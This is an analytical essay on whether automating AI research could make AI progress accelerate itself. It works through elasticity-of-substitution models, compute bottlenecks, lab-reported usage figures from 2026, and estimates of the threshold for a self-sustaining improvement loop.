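**research output = (½ × K^r + ½ × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

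K is the computing available for experiments and L is research labour. Both start at 1, and the two coefficients of ½ give them equal shares in research. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1. As labour grows without limit, the term with L shrinks to nothing, leaving (½)^(−1) = 2, so unlimited labour can only double the group's output. This matches the earlier limit for a group that makes half its work instant, because Amdahl's law is the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5.

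If σ is 0.7, the limit is (½)^(−2.33), or about 5. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no limit.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

The limits also depend on the assumption of equal shares. If labour's weight is three quarters instead of a half, the limit at an elasticity of 0.7 rises from 5 to 25. If its weight is one quarter, the limit falls to 2.

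Nearly unlimited labour is more plausible than it sounds. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens to do a person's day of work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, although the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The calculation also assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing to run than today's models.

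These AI researchers would need chips too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the computing needed to run them as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labour, computing for experiments, training compute and data. Any chips the laboratory moves from experiments to AI researchers would reduce K, so the table overstates what extra labour can do.

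### What the elasticity might be

Erdil and Barnett, in their Epoch AI essay, take an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. They conclude that if AI research is similar, the acceleration from better software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. The table shows why, since at 0.7 the first tenfold increase in labour multiplies output by 2.4, the second by 1.5 and the third by 1.2.

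But a factory is a weak guide to a software laboratory, and Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for AI research. They also point out that, of the software fields they examined, AI has had both the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in experimental compute, each three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how well labour could replace them.

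Other estimates from outside AI are mostly below 1 too. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the tasks that make up the American economy. Their evidence for a figure below 1 is that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent after 2000, even as computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. They add that labour and capital substitute for each other more easily once firms can change which tasks they automate. An estimate based on a fixed way of working may therefore be too low for a laboratory that has time to reorganise.

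Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips would probably stop AI research from accelerating itself indefinitely. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Over this period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to a 1 per cent fall in its relative cost by using 2 per cent more computing per employee, the elasticity is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which would mean labour can easily replace computing.

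They then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than pay, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the second model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

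So the two models cover nearly the whole range from no bottleneck to a complete one. The data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, even though that number is one of the most important quantities to measure for that model.

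The first model's estimate is also uncertain. Calculating the price of computing differently lowered the estimated elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below 1, but with equal shares it would still allow output to rise more than 300-fold. In practice, whether the elasticity is near 0.5 or near 0.9 matters more than whether it is just above or just below 1.

### Spending the savings on computing

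All these limits assume a fixed amount of computing, but a group that no longer has to pay for labour can usually spend the money on something else.

Suppose the group spends half its budget on labour and half on computing. If labour becomes free, the group can buy twice as many chips. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited labour, output is 2 × K, so doubling computing (K) raises the limit on output from 2 to 4. With an elasticity of 0.7, the limit rises from 5 to 10.

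In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) allows for this kind of reorganisation and still finds strong limits. Jones starts with a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and has an elasticity of 0.5. If AI becomes infinitely good at everything machines already do, research speeds up by a factor of only 2.25. If AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks people do, the factor is 4. If it takes over nine tenths of those tasks, the factor is 225.

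The number of tasks AI takes over can therefore matter far more than how well it does each one. In the same example, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until AI takes over about half of the human tasks. If it takes over 60 per cent, machines must become about 100 times more productive to reach that acceleration, but if it takes over 80 per cent, they need to become only about 10 times more productive.

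The elasticity of 0.5 is about the median that Jones and Ahmadpoor found in an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But that study measured how researchers' contributions combine within teams, not how well people and computers replace each other. Jones expects AI to do much more for pure mathematics and software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, than for fields that depend on experiments. AI research involves both kinds of work.

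Jones also assumes that the price of machines stays the same, which is reasonable for one group. But if every AI laboratory tried to double its computing at once, chips would become more expensive, and making more of them would take time.

### Many small gains or a few rare ones

Suppose the group has made half its work instant, as in the first calculation, and has enough spare computing power to run twice as many projects. The benefit depends on where the group's progress comes from.

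If progress comes from many small gains, automation works well. Suppose that before automating, the group tested 100 small ideas a year, and ten of them each made its model 1 per cent more efficient. Efficiency rose by about 10 per cent a year. With twice as many tests, it rises by 22 per cent a year.

Eventually the small gains run out. If the current design allows 200 of them, their combined effect is to make the model 7.3 times more efficient. The group used to need 20 years to find them all and now needs 10. Automation has brought the gains forward by up to ten years without increasing their number.

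Now suppose progress depends on one large training run. If the code takes 10 days to write and the run takes 90, instant coding makes the group only 1.1 times as fast. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run for the largest models can take three months or more.

A rare discovery may instead depend on asking the right question. Suppose one question in 1,000 leads to a landmark discovery, nobody can tell which, and the group can test ten a year. Its chance of finding one within ten years is about 10 per cent. Testing twenty a year raises the chance to 18 per cent. Even here, faster routine work helps if it lets the group test more questions. If the value of discoveries is heavy-tailed, testing more questions also makes the best discovery much better. But it doesn't help if the right question is not among those the group would consider.

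Better judgement would help more. If the group became five times better at picking questions, its chance within ten years would be 39 per cent, even at the old ten tests a year. Choosing questions took only 10 of the 100 days in the first table, so making that step instant would speed up the work by a factor of only 1.1. Time saved understates the value of a step like this, because doing it better makes all the later work more productive.

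The two kinds of progress also depend on each other. Suppose a landmark discovery arrives every 30 years and makes 200 new small gains possible, which take the group 20 years to work through. If automation cuts those 20 years to 10, people enjoy the gains sooner, but the group then waits 20 years for the next discovery instead of 10, so average progress over the 30 years stays the same. If the small gains had taken 60 years to work through, the group would have been falling behind the discoveries, and doubling its speed would have doubled its average progress. So whether the next hour of AI work should go into small improvements or new ideas depends partly on how many good small improvements remain.

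### Cheaper experiments and better researchers

The strongest reason to doubt a computing bottleneck is that researchers may learn to do without large experiments. If the group can get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, it can run ten times as many on the same chips. This is equivalent to multiplying K by ten in the formula, which raises the limit on output from 2 to 20 when the elasticity is 0.5.

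More efficient software does not necessarily provide this benefit. It reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but the laboratory can use the same improvement to train a more powerful model. If experiments have to grow with that model, the group can still run only as many as before. A better way to predict the results of large experiments from small ones would help. Researchers already do this to some extent, but the transformer's history shows that small tests can miss the methods that matter most at large scale.

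Chan and colleagues call the evidence on the computing bottleneck mixed, and say researchers might switch to methods that need less computing or find improvements that require no experiments. Clancy argues more generally that if extra data analysis can replace experiments, machines that can only analyse data might speed up research almost as much as machines that can do everything. But Clancy still thinks the tasks only people can do will be important bottlenecks in much of innovation.

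More capable AI could also reduce the number of experiments that research needs. Because L is a quantity, the formula implies that some number of ordinary researchers is equivalent to one brilliant researcher. But Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace a genius. For example, a thousand copies of a system with poor judgement might all recommend the same useless experiment.

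In the imaginary group, better judgement can help more when success is rarer. If one small idea in ten works, perfect judgement would make every test succeed, which would make testing ten times as productive. If one question in 1,000 leads to a landmark discovery, perfect judgement could make the search up to 1,000 times as productive. So if AI develops excellent research taste, the benefit could be much larger for landmark discoveries than for small improvements, the opposite of what agents' record in the speedrun would suggest.

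Even a very capable system would still face some delays. It might need the result of one experiment before it could design the next, just as drug developers have to wait for a trial to finish. Chan and colleagues mention one workaround, which is to keep improving a trained model instead of starting a new one each time, but they say it is unclear how far this can go.

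## AI laboratories in 2026: which research tasks set the pace

The imaginary research group spent 40 of every 100 days on coding and 10 on choosing questions. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for a real AI laboratory, but OpenAI and Anthropic have released figures on what their researchers use AI agents for and how often the agents succeed. Both companies chose which figures to release and have an incentive to impress investors.

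### What AI researchers do all day

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. The phases contain more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems. Epoch AI rates how far AI has automated each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Epoch AI calls these ratings subjective, so usage records and tests are better evidence.

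Coding is the most automated task. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76 per cent of the time, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, so the rise is more informative than the 76 per cent figure itself. People still review much of the code, which has become a bottleneck.

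Agents also do much of the running and debugging of experiments. When a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help, and that one support team has stopped holding office hours. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 per cent on an internal debugging test and its predecessor 50. But agents still need help with longer jobs. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

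Agents can design experiments if someone gives them a goal and a way to score the results. Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of zero meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100 meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 in about a week. The agents reached 97 after 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

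There is much less evidence on preparing data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes companies paying experts to demonstrate their work, including former investment bankers whom OpenAI reportedly hired to build financial models. This suggests that people still supply some of the most valuable data. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data. This is a serious gap because, in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, better data gave a larger gain than better training recipes.

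Agents do least in choosing research questions. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's phases of research and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share in August 2026. Planning may take fewer words than coding, so the small share alone doesn't show that agents plan badly. OpenAI says people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Researchers expected roughly this order two years earlier. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. They thought coding and debugging would be the easiest tasks to automate, and forming hypotheses and analysing results the hardest. One called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent over five years an extremely optimistic upper bound. That bound now looks too low.

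### Can AI choose the next step?

Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly. Favaro and Clark's essay describes 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Models received only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better.

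Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview raised this to 64 per cent in April 2026.

Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these results do not show that AI has better research judgement than people. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' proposals won only about 20 per cent of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64 per cent of the time when researchers choose badly and 20 per cent when they choose well, it would beat them overall only if they chose badly more than about 68 per cent of the time. The judge may also give higher scores to proposals that resemble its own.

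The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence, since every model faced the same moments. Even a model with worse judgement than a researcher could be useful as a second opinion, if the researcher can recognise when it is right. But the test covers only the next step within an investigation, and Anthropic says a large gap remains in choosing which investigation to start.

### Why reported speed-ups are too high

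Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The medians for three questions about the *value* of the work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

The two measures differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, the old work takes 20 hours, and the other 20 go into charts and tools that would have taken 200 hours to make by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 240 hours, so the researcher seems six times as fast. But if each of those 200 hours is worth only a tenth as much as an hour of the old work, the charts and tools add the equivalent of 20 hours, and the week's work is worth only 1.5 times as much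 as before (60 ÷ 40).

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on them.

Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about an earlier METR trial in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. In that trial, AI slowed the developers down. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and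 was confident that both had overstated the gain.

A new trial would be more reliable than a survey, but trials have become harder to run. METR (2026) had selection problems in its later productivity experiment, and it is considering shorter experiments and higher pay to improve compliance.

Anthropic's figures are larger. In March 2026 it polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which reduces the effect of extra, less valuable tasks. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

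The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This is a poor measure of progress, because a longer program is not necessarily a better one. Writing code is also only one part of research, and extra code achieves little until chips are available to run it.

In the six months to July 2026, the share of OpenAI's research computing that went to running coding agents grew 100-fold. OpenAI did not publish the share itself, but it must have been 1 per cent or less at the start. The company says that such figures do not measure research progress.

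By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Agent-days measure running time, including time spent on failed attempts. Among researchers who ran experiments, the number per person also reached a record in August. This is a closer measure of research progress, but agents explain only part of the increase because OpenAI also had many more chips than in 2025.

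### When AI progress would feed itself

Unlike solar panels, AI can help with the research that improves it. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough to produce self-sustaining acceleration, their term for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. Automating all AI research would not guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new improvements could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

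The condition multiplies the three links in the loop:

**return to research × gain in research effort per capability point × capability points from better algorithms > 1**

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both tripled each year, so the return is 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points multiplied by the natural logarithm of the gain in efficiency, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). The middle link must therefore be at least:

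1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

To keep efficiency growing at a constant rate, each extra point must raise research output by about 15 per cent. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency double research effort. Growth speeds up only if each point adds more. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

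To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's fourfold figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. If those 16 points brought a fourfold gain, each was worth:

ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

This is 9 per cent, well below the 15 per cent threshold. To reach it, the 16 points would have had to multiply research output by nearly 12.

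The true figure is probably lower than 9 per cent. A twofold gain, the highest of METR's three medians for the value of work, would give about 4 per cent. The fourfold estimate also covers only labour, and research needs chips too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third in research, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort only about 1.6 times, which would give 3 per cent per point.

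The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The next table varies only this rate and keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
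| 3-fold (the main calculation) | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold (a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that covers all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

The threshold falls below 9 per cent under the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress, which reverses the conclusion, while acceleration is a long way off under the slowest. The slow estimate matters because the transformer's advantage grew with scale. If much of the measured progress in algorithms needed ever larger training runs, that progress would not continue on a fixed stock of chips.

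An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. To reach the threshold, the last eight points alone would have had to bring a 3.4-fold gain, leaving only a 1.2-fold gain for the first eight. That seems unlikely, but it is possible because agents became much more useful in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. The claim that it is not yet self-sustaining holds under their main assumptions, but not under all the estimates they cite.

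Another suggested method estimates the gain per point from spending. It multiplies the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by a number for the value of better models relative to more copies. Older estimates put that number between 0.15 and 0.3, so a laboratory would reach the 15 per cent threshold only by spending between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. No laboratory has published the share it spends.

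### Growth spurts

AI may improve some parts of model development much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only the second. As with the group that automated half its work, overall efficiency can at most double. But someone watching only the second process might at first think an unlimited acceleration had begun.

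A spurt can also end because a process reaches a natural limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement to the program can more than double its speed.

AI will probably first improve the parts that take little time and money to test. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol, working by itself, made several improvements to how efficiently the company runs its models. In a video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic says Claude Mythos got the company's models running on AMD's chips in three days, with almost no human help. Moving to a new kind of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months.

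Anthropic also gives each new model the same small training program to speed up. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these figures do not represent real training speed-ups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the original program leaves.

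New model designs are more expensive to test, so AI may improve them more slowly. If so, the current burst of efficiency gains could be temporary, like the single jump in the apple-picking model.

Spurts could also speed up AI research while bringing less benefit to the rest of the economy. AI might become excellent at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at other work, because many other jobs have no quick test of success.

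### The case for faster acceleration

The calculation above holds the number of chips fixed. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) instead allows several feedback loops to work together. For example, better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the strengths of these loops add up, so progress can accelerate even if no single loop is strong enough to accelerate it alone.

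With Anthropic's fourfold gain, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56 (0.087 × 6.5), so the other loops would need to supply 0.44 for the total to reach 1. If the extra money went only into larger training runs, each capability point would have to raise that spending by about 7 per cent (0.44 ÷ 6.5). This may be possible, since AI companies' revenues have been growing about threefold a year. However, much of that growth may not come from better models, and investors provide most of the money for research. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build, so the loops that depend on them are slower than the software loop.

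Forethought is more optimistic about software alone. Its essay on data considers a stage when a company's AI systems, working without people, could make as much research progress as its researchers could without recent AI. Forethought guesses that people and AI together might then progress ten times as fast as people alone. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues concerns an earlier stage, so both could be right.

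A common objection is that AI would run out of useful data. Forethought replies that better algorithms reach the same capability with less data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. It accepts that laboratories now improve their data largely by collecting what human experts already know, which will not be enough once AI is better than the experts. It also accepts that when AI invents a new technique, there will be no textbooks and blog posts about it for the next model to learn from.

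Forethought argues that these problems would slow each step by about the same proportion, and so would not prevent acceleration. For example, if successive advances that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months each take 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each step is still half as long as the one before.

The argument depends on the delay staying proportional. If the extra difficulty doubled at each step, the same three advances would take 12 months each and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons, such as AI learning to create its own training material, to expect a one-time delay, but it has no data from models that have surpassed human experts across AI research.

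Forethought regards methods that need large training runs as a more serious obstacle. If algorithms improved only half as fast without growth in training compute, the return to research would halve, and the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would double to about 31 per cent. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly prevent a software-driven acceleration.

### Which tasks matter most

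Favaro and Clark take the incremental view. They write that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this kind of work, so they expect AI research to keep accelerating even if AI never develops good research taste.

Landmark discoveries can contribute a lot even though they are rare. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer alone accounted for most of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. After 2019, better data contributed more than better model recipes. Which research tasks matter most over the next few years therefore depends on whether those years resemble the whole period or only its later part.

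The table gives a rough ranking for each case, with 1 as the most important. The automation levels use Epoch AI's scale but are estimates from the evidence above, not Epoch AI's own ratings.

| Task | Automation in 2026 (0–5) | Rank if increments dominate | Rank if landmarks dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and debugging experiments | 3–4 | 1 | 2 |
| Preparing data | 2–3 | 2 | 6 |
| Coding | 4 | 3 | 5 |
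| Interpreting results | 2–3 | 4 | 3 |
| Designing experiments | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Choosing questions | 1–2 | 6 | 1 |

If growth comes mainly from incremental improvements, a laboratory gains most from running a larger number of reliable experiments on the same chips. Agents can help by catching bugs before a run starts and restarting failed runs overnight. Work on data ranks second because it has produced large gains and seems suited to trial and error. Coding ranks lower because agents already do most of it. The remaining coding work is largely review, so improving review may now help more than speeding up programming.

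If progress comes mostly from landmark discoveries, the most valuable experiments are large ones, because small tests can fail to show how well a method like the transformer works. A laboratory can run only a few large experiments, so its choice of ideas matters a great deal, as it did for the imaginary group searching for one good question in 1,000. Interpreting results is also important, because the first test of a new idea often gives a weak or confusing result.

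### Is research taste the scarce input?

Several kinds of evidence suggest that research taste is the hardest part of AI research to automate. Agents do little high-level planning at OpenAI, and agents usually lost to Anthropic's researchers when the researchers had chosen well. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open questions dropped their most ambitious ideas too soon. Forethought suggests this difficulty may be because models can learn from a huge amount of code but very little material that demonstrates good research taste.

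Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. When ideas are plentiful, choosing between them becomes more valuable, and that takes taste, which is a different skill from generating ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, but a proposal that sounds good may still fail when someone tests it.

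However, a task can be hard to automate without limiting progress. The main rival explanation is a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing for one kind of Astra training fell by 59 per cent within a week. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

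Chips and research taste can both be scarce at once, since good judgement matters most when each test uses a lot of computing power. Taste may also stop being scarce. Favaro and Clark point out that AI models once struggled to explain jokes and then learned to, and they suggest that models could learn research taste too. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent in five months is consistent with this, though it covers only small decisions.

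Laboratories could more easily find out what limits their progress by asking their research managers. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking how much more progress the managers would make with twice the researchers and the same chips, with twice the chips and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both. To test the value of taste directly, laboratories could also ask how much more progress they would make with the same staff and chips if the team chose its experiments as well as its best member does.
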